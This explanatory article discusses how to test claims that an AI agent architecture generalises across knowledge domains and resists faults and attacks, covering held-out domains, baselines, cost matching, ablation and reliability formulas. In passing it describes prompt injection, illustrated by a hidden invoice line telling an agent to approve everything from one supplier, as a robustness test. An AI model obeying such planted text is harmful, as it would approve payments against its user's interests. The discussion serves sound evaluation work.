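# Testing whether a reasoning agent's architecture works across knowledge domains and under attack

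## What the claim says and what would count against it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in repeated steps, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, with each step depending on the results of the last. People who build agents often claim that their design works in any field and withstands broken tools and hostile input. A validation suite is the collection of tasks, graders, test conditions and analysis rules that other people can use to judge such a claim. A grader is the program, person or model that decides whether the agent did the task. The claim needs to be made more specific before anyone writes a task, because almost any result could be consistent with "general and robust".

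### Model, architecture, agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as the language model by itself, which keeps no memory between calls and cannot act on its own. The architecture is everything engineers build around the model: prompts (standing instructions), tools, memory, and the control logic that runs each step. An agent is one model joined to one architecture. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives students the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where "harness" means the architecture. Other papers say "scaffold". Some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before the model runs and "harness" for the program that runs it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that this distinction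 does not hold in practice.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to check an invoice for 40 chairs against its purchase order and approve the invoice if the two match.

1. The architecture puts together one long text, made up of its standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request and a list of tools (here a document search and an approval command), and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns a line of text requesting the invoice. It cannot open anything itself.
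3. The architecture recognises the line as a tool request, runs the search and adds the invoice, for €4,200, to the end of the text.
4. The model receives the whole text again, since it kept nothing from the previous call, and returns a request for the purchase order. The architecture fetches it: 40 chairs at €100 each, plus delivery.
5. That leaves €200 to explain. The model requests the delivery terms, which allow a charge of up to €250.
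6. The model requests approval, and the architecture runs the command. The model then signals that it has finished, and the loop stops. It would also have stopped if the time or money had run out.

A different architecture could have changed this at several points. It might have cut the oldest text once the context grew long, required a written plan before the first search, or blocked the approval until a second check had gone through. So a test of an agent tests the architecture and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. A flight-booking agent may end by reporting that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the invoice, the grader has to look in the accounting system.

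Testing an agent's components one at a time would miss many failures. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating such systems and argues that failures often come from how the planner, memory, tools and users interact. Even if the search tool works and the model reads invoices correctly, the agent can still give a wrong approval if the architecture drops the delivery terms from the text before the last step.

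### What one average score leaves out

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, use the word "benchmark" for a dataset paired with a scoring metric. For an agent, this means a fixed list of tasks and a rule for marking them. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks completed. A domain is a field with its own facts, rules, tools and kinds of task, such as contract law or network operations. An agent that completes 95% of the tasks in each of two domains, 80% in a third and 10% in a fourth averages 70%, and so does an agent that completes 70% in all four. The average does not distinguish these agents or give any information about a fifth domain.

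The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately. Concluding that it can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra is a short step, because the two kinds of problem share techniques, but the same evidence gives only thin support for the claim that it has reached human-expert mathematical reasoning. The claim that an architecture works in any field goes far beyond results on a list of tasks. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, that people generalise some evaluation results beyond the test setting without justification, and they list how far results carry from one domain to another as an open question.

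Whether an agent holds up under pressure is a separate question from whether it works across domains. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of 100 grade-school arithmetic problems. Every model's performance collapsed at some point once the instructions conflicted. All four also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, computing an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. Accuracy on the original 100 problems would not have revealed these failures. The models were small or older and answered without tools, so the failure rates may not hold for current agents.

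Even without an attack, the result of a single attempt is unreliable. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations five times per task, and in 42% of cases some attempts finished and others did not. Their time limits of 5 to 20 minutes were tight, which probably raised the figure.

### Four parts that can each fail

A claim becomes testable once it specifies what is being tested, which domains and kinds of stress it covers, and what the agent is compared with. If it leaves any of these open, the developers can explain away a bad result. If the agent does poorly in chemistry, they can reply that a stronger model would have managed, or that they never meant to include chemistry. If it fails when a tool breaks, they can say that no agent could have coped. If it only matches a simpler design, they can say that it still does useful work.

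The claim may be about one agent or about an architecture used with any model, and these are very different claims. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) describes tests on unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7%, for about $26,000, in an architecture that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same setting, it scored 98.6%, for about $17,000, in an architecture that preserved its private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* traces a similar jump by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the same two features. Each score reflects the model and architecture together, so these results don't show how much the better architecture would help a different model. Supporting a claim about the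 architecture itself requires testing each of several models in each of several architectures. *When Agents Fail* (2026) recommends the same design for explaining failures.

Nobody can test an agent in every domain, but it can be tested in a list of domains chosen by a stated rule. The most important fact about the list is which domains the developers had already seen. A held-out domain is one that nobody used while designing or tuning the agent. If an architecture beats a simpler one by 12 points in the domains its developers used and by 3 points in held-out domains, its generalisation gap is 9 points. The 3-point lead is the better guide to its advantage in a new domain.

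A claim that an agent is robust should specify what it is robust to. A perturbation changes the input or the surroundings without hostile intent and should leave the right answer unchanged, as when the bookkeeper's request is reworded. A fault is a failure such as a tool timing out. An attack comes from someone with hostile intent. In a prompt injection, for instance, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a line in the invoice telling it to approve everything from this supplier. Resistance to one of these is weak evidence of resistance to the others. A claim about attack also needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources, because an architecture that stops a careless attacker may still fail against a patient one.

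The claim also involves a comparison with a baseline, which is a simpler architecture run with the same model, tasks and budget. An architecture that calls the model three times at each step may win only because it spends more, and a baseline with three times the money might have done as well. A higher score doesn't always cost more, and in ARC Prize's test it cost less. Either way, readers need both the score and the cost.

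Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that architectures often matter more than models on long tasks. They also describe an experimental result that would falsify this claim, which is unusual for a paper.

### Whether the test measures the ability it names

A claim that an architecture improves reasoning can fix all four parts and still fail because the tasks do not measure reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed a way to assess tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which one can measure directly (accuracy on the questions in a given textbook), from a construct, which one can measure only through stand-ins (mathematical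 reasoning). "Completes customs tasks" is close to a criterion, while "reasons well" and "robust" are constructs.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, is the largest check on how language-model benchmarks handle this. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out articles that did not fit the topic, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its makers' conclusions.

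Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% chose at least some of their material because it was easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so in the other 84% readers could not tell whether a lead was real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

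These figures count only what is written in the papers. A benchmark may be sound even if its paper includes no argument for that, and the arguments that do appear may be weak. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. One main reviewer coded most articles, and where two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). Still, only an enormous coding error could raise 16% to a satisfactory figure.

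Bean and colleagues discuss the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its makers offered as a probe of informal reasoning. Answering correctly requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. The makers knew this and gave their own model a calculator, but the calculator was not part of the benchmark, so teams' scores could differ merely because their set-ups did. The reviewers conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but that problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

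### What can pass for reasoning

Recall is the best-studied process that can be mistaken for reasoning. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) treat reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has been found so far. Many questions in so-called reasoning benchmarks need no such search. One asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. A model that has seen the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can answer, but a person who hasn't seen it could hardly work it out. Other questions can be answered by word association. One asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and "populated areas" is one of the options. Practice can also remove the need to reason. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have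 to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand can complete the next by habit.

*MemoReason* (2026) tested how much recall adds to a score by replacing the people and things in documents with fictitious ones and asking nine models questions about the documents. Where the replacement also changed the correct answer, all nine did significantly worse on reasoning questions. On the arithmetic questions among them, six models dropped significantly, by 4.7% to 7.2%. Where the answer stayed the same, only three of the nine models dropped significantly. Drops of this size suggest that recall raises reasoning scores but doesn't account for most of them.

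The opposite mistake is to find a shortcut and conclude that the ability is missing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examined MNLI, a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and found that models could solve much of it without the words a human reader would need. Yet every language model in the study got 93% to 98% right on new items without these shortcuts. The models could draw the inference, but their MNLI scores could not show whether they had done so.

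Results across many benchmarks also suggest that the label "reasoning" is used loosely. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks resembled one another about as much as they resembled rankings from benchmarks for other abilities, such as knowledge. In some cases, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. This may be partly because strong models are strong at most things. All the tasks were single questions with single answers, so the result does not transfer directly to agents. Even so, it makes a bare claim that an agent "scores higher on reasoning" hard to interpret.

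With agents, access to tools and information is probably the larger confound. Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much they told an agent about a scientific task, from nothing extra to a full recipe, and this affected results more than either the time allowed or the size of the model. An architecture that also gives the agent better instructions will therefore look as if it reasons better. A code interpreter can have the same effect. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 with one, it wrote its own maze solvers, and ARC Prize asked readers to treat the result as the combined performance of model and tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) frames the question as whether an agent still needs the intended ability to succeed.

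The remaining confound is output format. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a structured form that can itself be difficult for models to produce. An agent faces such a requirement with every tool request. If one architecture repairs a missing bracket and the other counts it as a failed step, the first will score higher even if both plan equally well. Bean and colleagues advise testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

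### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company has built a planning-and-checking architecture. Before the first action, it has the model write a plan. Before the last action, it makes a separate call to the same model to compare the result with the request and the documents, and it sends the work back if they disagree. The baseline is a plain tool loop like the one in the invoice task. The control logic enforces the check rather than leaving it to an instruction in the prompt. This matters because Wiedmann and colleagues found that asking an agent to verify its answer had little effect on whether it did so, while giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially.

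The invented suite has eight domains of 30 tasks each. The company used three during development (accounting, contract review and software repair) and held out the other five (clinical guidelines, chemistry, customs rules, archival history and network operations). This gives 90 development tasks and 150 held-out tasks. Both architectures run on the same model with the same tools, reference documents, repair of malformed tool requests and spending limit per task, so differences in these cannot explain a lead.

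The company's testable claim, dated before the first held-out run, is that with this model, the planning-and-checking architecture completes at least five percentage points more of the held-out tasks than the plain loop, keeps that lead when tools fail, and is compromised by prompt injection less often. This is narrower than saying the agent "reasons reliably in any field", as the company's brochure might. Five points is the smallest lead the company thinks worth the extra complexity. The plausible range in the table is a confidence interval, the span of true values that fit the results reasonably well.

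| Invented claim | Refuted if | Undecided if |
|---|---|---|
| A lead of at least 5 points, averaged over the five held-out domains | the whole plausible range lies below 5 | the range includes 5 |
| A lead of at least 5 points in the same domains when some tool calls fail | the whole range lies below 5 | the range includes 5 |
| A lower attack success rate than the plain loop's (the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached) | the whole range for the difference lies above zero | the range includes zero |

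A held-out lead with a plausible range from −3 to 4 points would refute the first line, however well the architecture did in accounting. A range from −2 to 14 would be inconclusive. A hopeful developer might report its midpoint of 6 as a success, but the data would fit a harmful architecture and a very good one almost equally well.

The claim also requires the average lead to stay above zero whichever single domain the analyst leaves out. A result that fails this requirement counts as undecided at best. Without it, a lead of 25 points in customs rules and none in the other four domains would still average five points, but it would not show that the architecture works across domains. With 30 tasks in a domain, each task is worth 3.3 points of that domain's score, so two or three lucky tasks could produce a five-point lead there.

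## Separating the architecture's effect from the model's

The invented company's claim covers one model. A customer who changes models next year will want to know whether planning and checking would still help. To find out, the developers have to run each of several architectures with each of several models on the same tasks, and match the cost of the runs or at least report it. They then remove components to see which ones produce the gain, and test whether one component's effect depends on another.

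### Crossing architectures with models

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example of how much the architecture can add to a score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it reached 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games only with an adapted setup. In the benchmark's standard architecture it scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 99.9% in the adapted setup and 62.7% in the standard one. The newer model therefore gained 7.6 points in the standard architecture and 0.1 in the adapted one, where almost no improvement was possible.

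Comparisons that change both the model and the architecture are easy to misread. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard architecture. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, in a different architecture, is 92 points higher. With both models in the standard architecture, the difference is 55 points, and the other 37 come from changing the architecture, so crediting the better model with all 92 overstates its effect. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the architecture's effect instead, since most of the difference remains when the architecture stays the same.

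The architecture can also change how much other settings matter. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard architecture, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one. A team that tested only the adapted architecture would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters.

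*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tests nearly every combination of its architectures and models, using an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent's code, prompts and tools stayed the same in three environments: the ARC-AGI-3 games, the labyrinths of AGI Maze and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. Two versions of the agent differed in one instruction. The baseline told the model to continue until it had completed the task. The "Stop-and-report" version told it to continue only while it felt confident, and otherwise to stop and report the difficulty. Nobody read these reports. A script reminded the model of its goal and told it to carry on.

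For ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov added two architectures made for that benchmark. One was Stop-and-report plus a script that restarts lost games. The other was a specialised agent from earlier work. It also restarts lost games by script, but it files its observations by level and attempt and requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works. The table gives the average scores, which combine the levels completed with how few actions the agent needed. The figures in brackets are the weighted tokens used, in millions. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

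| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

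The four architectures finish in the same order in every row of the grid, which is the kind of evidence needed to credit the architecture rather than the model. Both models come from one company, though, so the order might not hold for other companies' models. At extra-high effort, moving the baseline from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 20 points at almost the same cost, while keeping GPT-5.5 and moving to the specialised architecture added 21 points at four times the cost.

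It is harder to tell whether the architecture matters less with a stronger model, because the answer depends on the measure. The specialised agent's lead over the baseline fell from 26 points in the top row to 8 in the bottom one. But the share of the baseline's shortfall from a perfect score that it removed rose from 35% to 79%. In the bottom row that shortfall was only 10 points, so the lead could not have been larger than that. Developers should choose the measure before they see the results, and include tasks hard enough that the strongest agent still fails some of them.

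The new instruction, stop-and-report, had a weaker effect in the other two environments. On AGI Maze, it beat the baseline in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the differences ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points. Rodionov had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and had not used AGI Maze to select it, so the maze results are the better evidence that it helps elsewhere, though only in another kind of game. Each average comes from two or three passes through the tasks, and the smallest differences could easily be chance.

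A crossed comparison also needs a rule for technical failures. Agents run longer on tasks they find hard, so a server failure is more likely to interrupt those tasks. Rerunning only the interrupted tasks would give agents extra attempts at them. When a failure prevented a block of tasks from being completed, Rodionov discarded and reran the whole block.

### Matching the cost

In every row of Rodionov's table, the more successful architecture also costs more. Stop-and-report cost 2% to 52% more than the baseline on ARC-AGI-3, and the specialised agent cost more still. The gains might come from better procedures, extra computation or both, and Rodionov notes that the experiments cannot separate these explanations. Success may also raise the cost, because an agent that reaches a new level can go on spending where another has stopped.

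Extra computation is a more plausible explanation for the gains in some rows than in others. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the scripted restarts tripled the cost of Stop-and-report and raised its score by 11 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, they raised the cost by only 11% and the score by 7 points. It seems unlikely that 11% more computation would produce a 7-point gain by itself, but only a baseline given the same extra budget could test this.

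The simplest way to match costs is to set a common spending limit per task, as in the invented suite. But the architectures may still spend different amounts. The plain loop might usually stop after using half its allowance, while the planning-and-checking architecture uses nearly all of it. The developers can then let the plain loop use the rest, for example by making a second attempt and choosing between the two answers without help from the grader. They should run the plain loop at several budgets, since a larger budget doesn't always help, and compare the architectures at similar actual cost.

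Setting every agent to the same reasoning effort does not equalise cost either, because an agent that spends less on each step can take many more steps. With the standard ARC-AGI-3 architecture, GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, while its run with no reasoning effort cost about $50,000 and scored 27 points lower.

The result also depends on how one counts tokens. Rodionov counts an output token as one unit, a new input token as a sixth of a unit, and a cached input token, which the provider has already processed in an earlier request, as a sixtieth. These weights are modelled on prices and do not measure computation. With caching, Wiedmann and colleagues paid 59% to 66% less for Claude Sonnet 5 than they would have at its list price without caching. An architecture that keeps sending the model the same long text may therefore look more expensive when cached tokens are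 counted at full weight than when they are discounted. Reporting new input, cached input and output tokens separately, along with dollars and elapsed time, lets readers apply their own prices.

### Removing one component at a time

A higher score for the whole architecture does not show which component caused it. To find out, researchers usually remove one component, rerun the same tasks and measure how far the score falls, a procedure called ablation. They can also add a component and measure the gain. Rodionov added only scripted restarts to the general agent, which recovered 34% to 60% of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised agent.

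Moving the restart decision from the model to a script improved the score on its own, without adding any knowledge of the games. The model already had instructions to restart after a loss and to avoid unnecessary restarts. The rest of the gap is still unexplained, because the specialised agent's filing system, written account and prompts all changed together.

Removing the final check from the planning-and-checking architecture also removes a model call, so a drop in score might come from losing the comparison or merely from losing the computation. A useful control replaces the check with a call of similar length that makes no comparison, such as one asking the model to summarise its work. If the score does not drop under this control, the check was not working the way its designers thought.

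Removing components one at a time can still mislead when the components work together. Suppose that in a pilot on 100 invoice tasks, the plain loop completes 60, a version with only the plan completes 62, one with only the check completes 63, and the full architecture completes 70.

Removing the plan from the full architecture lowers the count from 70 tasks to 63, and removing the check instead lowers it to 62. These losses of 7 and 8 add up to 15 tasks, although the full architecture is only 10 ahead of the plain loop. Adding the plan alone to the plain loop gains 2 tasks, and adding the check alone gains 3, for a total of only 5. The other 5 tasks are gained only when the plan and the check are both present, perhaps because planning leads the agent to collect the documents that the check needs. Developers have to run all four versions to measure this interaction. The number of versions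 doubles with each component, so with many components they may have to test combinations of only the few most likely to interact.

Wiedmann and colleagues carried out a full crossing on a larger scale. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models in four tasks: estimating the redshift of galaxies, answering astronomy questions, classifying DNA sequences and predicting how RNA folds. They varied five factors:

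- how much the agent knew about the task (four levels)
- whether the model reasoned before acting and kept that reasoning (three)
- how strongly the prompt asked for verification (four)
- the time limit (three)
- the size of the model (three)

This gives 432 configurations. With five runs of each on each task, the main experiment came to 8,640 runs.

Some effects changed direction depending on how much information the agent had. On the redshift task, a score of 1 is perfect and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average. With no extra information, raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the mean score from −0.43 to −0.71. When the agent knew how to load and call the right specialist model, the same increase raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With a full recipe, it scored 0.75 at every time limit. Uninformed agents probably used the extra time to pursue a wrong approach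 further. Testing at only one level of information would have led to a misleading conclusion about the effect of time.

The evidence for a similar reversal between model sizes is weaker. With longer time limits, the smallest model's average score fell and the largest model's rose. But only completed runs received a score, and longer limits let some poor runs finish. When the researchers kept only configurations with at least three completed runs at every time limit, the smallest model's decline disappeared.

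The ranking of the factors also depended on the model. Information mattered most for the largest open-weight model, while the time limit mattered most for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who tuned an architecture for one of these models could easily focus on the wrong factor for the other.

The most relevant result for the invented company comes from Wiedmann and colleagues, who gave two models a tool that scored their current answer against the correct solution. On the three tasks where the specialist model was stronger than the language model, the share of the gap that the agents closed rose from 0.82 to 0.92 with one model and from 0.87 to 0.89 with the other. The cost per run rose by 46% and 40%, respectively. A check in real use has no access to the correct solution, so these gains probably overstate what the company's check could achieve.

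### Where the variation comes from

Before crediting any difference to a component, the developers need to know how much scores vary when the same configuration is run repeatedly. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, an average of 42% of configurations finished in only some of their runs, with a range of 18% to 72% across tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations accounted for 46% of the variance in scores (the average squared distance from the mean), and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for the other 54%.

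That 46% is the reliability of a single run, r. The reliability of an average over n runs is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), which gives 0.81 for five runs. This is just above the conventional threshold of 0.8, so the researchers advise using about five runs per configuration. Counting failed attempts as well raises the number of runs to 6.2. The advice applies to comparing configurations within one task, and more runs of that task cannot show whether the best configuration would also be best on another.

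Generalisability theory extends this calculation to several sources of variation. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. Suppose several examiners mark students' essays on several topics. A student's average mark depends on ability, but also on whether the topics suited the student and whether the examiners liked the student's writing style. Researchers can use the theory to estimate how much variance comes from each source, then predict how reliable the average would be with more topics or examiners.

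The analyst first chooses what to rank, called the object of measurement. Lasting differences between these objects are the signal, and anything else that could change their order is noise. Reliability is signal divided by signal plus noise. If the objects are students, for example, an examiner who marks everyone equally harshly adds no noise, because the order stays the same. An examiner who favours some students does add noise, and this kind shrinks only as the number of examiners grows.

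Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Nine benchmarks came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents run by researchers at Princeton. They supplied 29,923 of the runs, covering 54 models and 13 architectures, with each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model. The other 13 came from the Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult tasks, and served mainly to check the results. The reliability ranges come from the nine leaderboard benchmarks, six of which appear here:

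| Benchmark | Ranking whole agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
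| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

Across all nine, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of whole agents and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models, based on the same runs. The ranges differ because a good match between a model and its architecture is part of what a ranking of agents is meant to measure, but is noise in a ranking of models. The high figures for agents apply only to new tasks like those already in the same benchmark.

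Adding more tasks to each benchmark would barely improve the reliability of its model rankings. Even with unlimited tasks, the largest gain would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Each benchmark used only two or three architectures, and running more tasks on the same architectures doesn't reduce the noise they introduce. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set cost more than $47,000 to run, while about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

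Hardy and colleagues compared their adjusted model rankings with results on four outside benchmarks. The average rank agreement was 0.79, where 1 means identical order, compared with 0.46 for rankings by simple average score. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive. A reliable benchmark may also not be valid, because it can rank agents consistently on the wrong ability.

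The study is less informative about architectures than about models. Eleven of the 13 architectures had run on only one benchmark, often one they were built for, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's. In the pooled analysis, architectures and models had almost the same estimated spread (standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.78), but the plausible range for the architecture spread was much wider, at 0.06 to 1.74 compared with 0.52 to 1.07 for models. The researchers rule out causal claims about swapping one architecture for another.

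This leaves open whether architectures matter more than models, as Zhang and colleagues argue they do for long tasks. Bandel and colleagues, whose study Rodionov summarises, tested five architectures with each of five models on six benchmarks. Among closed-source models, they found that the choice of model explained more of the variation than the choice of architecture. Any such result depends on which models and architectures are tested, because the choice of model will appear to matter more when the models differ more from each other than the architectures do.

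An average can also hide changes in which tasks an agent completes. Two architectures may both complete 70% of the tasks but fail on different ones. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that results on individual tasks vary more with the architecture than with the model. Developers should therefore compare results task by task, especially if customers depend on tasks the old architecture could do.

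### Putting the architecture in the formula

The main formula in Hardy and colleagues' paper gives the reliability of a ranking of models. The version below is an adaptation that does not appear in their paper. It makes the architecture the object and treats models as one of the conditions that vary:

reliability = A / (A + AM/m + AD/d + ADM/(dm) + AT/(dt) + E/(dtm))

Here m is the number of models, d the number of domains and t the number of tasks per domain. The other letters are variances. The values in the table are invented, except the standard value for E.

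| Variance | What it measures | Value | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lasting differences between architectures | 0.10 | Nothing, since this is the signal |
| AM | Some architectures suit some models better | 0.20 | More models |
| AD | Some architectures suit some domains better | 0.30 | More domains |
| ADM | Some suit particular pairings of domain and model | 0.10 | More domains or models |
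| AT | Some suit particular tasks better | 0.50 | More tasks |
| E | Luck in a single run, and anything unexplained | 3.29 | More runs of any kind |

The variances are on the log-odds scale. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is 0 and a 73% chance is about 1. The value 3.29 is π²/3, the variance the statistical model uses for the randomness of a single pass or fail.

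If the developers test each architecture with one model on 300 tasks from one domain, the denominator is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.002 + 0.011 = 0.713, and the reliability is 0.10/0.713, or about 0.14. Nearly all the noise comes from having only one model and one domain, so even an unlimited number of tasks would leave the reliability at about 0.14.

Suppose they use three models and six domains with 17 tasks each. This takes 306 runs per architecture, almost the same number as before. The denominator falls to about 0.238, and the reliability rises to 0.42. Either change alone would raise reliability less. With 300 runs, reliability would be about 0.19 for three models in one domain and about 0.26 for one model in six domains.

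A reliability of 0.42 is still low. With these variances, the true gap between two architectures is typically about 0.45 on the log-odds scale, while the error in the measured gap is typically about 1.1 in the narrow design and 0.5 in the broad one. So even the broad design would often rank two similar architectures in the wrong order.

The formula also shows why advice to repeat runs and to seek variety can both be right. Repetition reduces only the part of E due to luck. Wiedmann and colleagues compared configurations within single tasks, where luck caused a large share of the variation. In the 300-task design, averaging over tasks has already reduced the E term to 0.011, so running everything five times would achieve almost nothing.

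This assumes that every architecture runs with every model on every task, and that the models and domains resemble those the claim covers. It also requires good estimates of the variances, and few exist yet. With the central estimates from Hardy and colleagues, and their benchmarks used in place of domains, the adapted formula gives about 0.40 for the narrow design and 0.80 for the broad one. But the broad design's result ranges from about 0.02 to 0.95 when only the spread between architectures varies across its plausible range, so the comparison between designs is more trustworthy than either number.

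The invented company's held-out test uses one model and 30 tasks in each of five domains, or 150 runs per architecture. With the invented variances, the formula gives a reliability of 0.25 for a claim about architectures in general. It gives 0.74 for the narrow claim about architectures with this one model, because the match between model and architecture then counts as signal. If the company instead ran ten tasks per domain with each of three models, the number of runs would stay the same, but the reliability would rise to 0.38 for the general claim and fall to 0.66 for a claim about any one of the models.

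## Choosing knowledge domains and holding some back

Adding domains to a test improves it only if the domains differ in ways that could make the architecture fail. Five kinds of paperwork that use the same tools and rules are closer to one domain than to five. Before running any tests, the developers of the planning-and-checking architecture need to describe how their domains differ and set a rule for holding some of them back.

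### How domains differ

Domains can differ in their facts, their rules of inference (how to get from the facts to a conclusion), their tools, the length of their tasks, the form of their answers and the consequences of a mistake. The table compares accounting, one of the company's development domains, with three held-out domains. All its details are invented.

| | Accounting | Customs rules | Archival history | Network operations |
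|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Invoices, orders, delivery terms | Tariff headings, past rulings | Letters, parish registers | Logs, device settings |
| Rules of inference | Amounts must agree within a limit | A specific heading overrides a general one | Conflicting sources need weighing | A cause must explain every symptom |
| Tools | Document search, approval command | Document search | Document search, image viewer | Command line on live devices |
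| Tool calls per task | 4 | 12 | 40 | 25 |
| Answer | Approve or reject | One tariff code | A short argued account | A changed setting |
| Cost of a mistake | A payment to recover | A fine | A wrong date in a catalogue | An outage |

The company's final check compares the result with the documents. In accounting, the documents are enough to judge the result, because the amounts either agree or don't. In archival history, two letters may disagree, and a check that sends back every answer that contradicts a document could make the agent abandon a correct conclusion. In network operations, the agent might cause an outage with its third command, long before the check runs.

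Xu (2026) had a similar result in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, where models rewrote the architecture they were running in. GPT-5.6 Sol added a routine that deletes older messages when a conversation grows too long, so that long tasks can continue. In a banking benchmark, the routine deleted messages containing the customer's requests, and in the first of three repetitions the new architecture scored below the one it replaced.

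### Why new names do not make a new domain

Suppose a tester turns the invoice for 40 chairs into an invoice for 40 stethoscopes and the furniture dealer into a medical supplier, but keeps the amounts and delivery terms. The task is still accounting despite the medical words, because the agent needs the same searches, subtraction and approval command.

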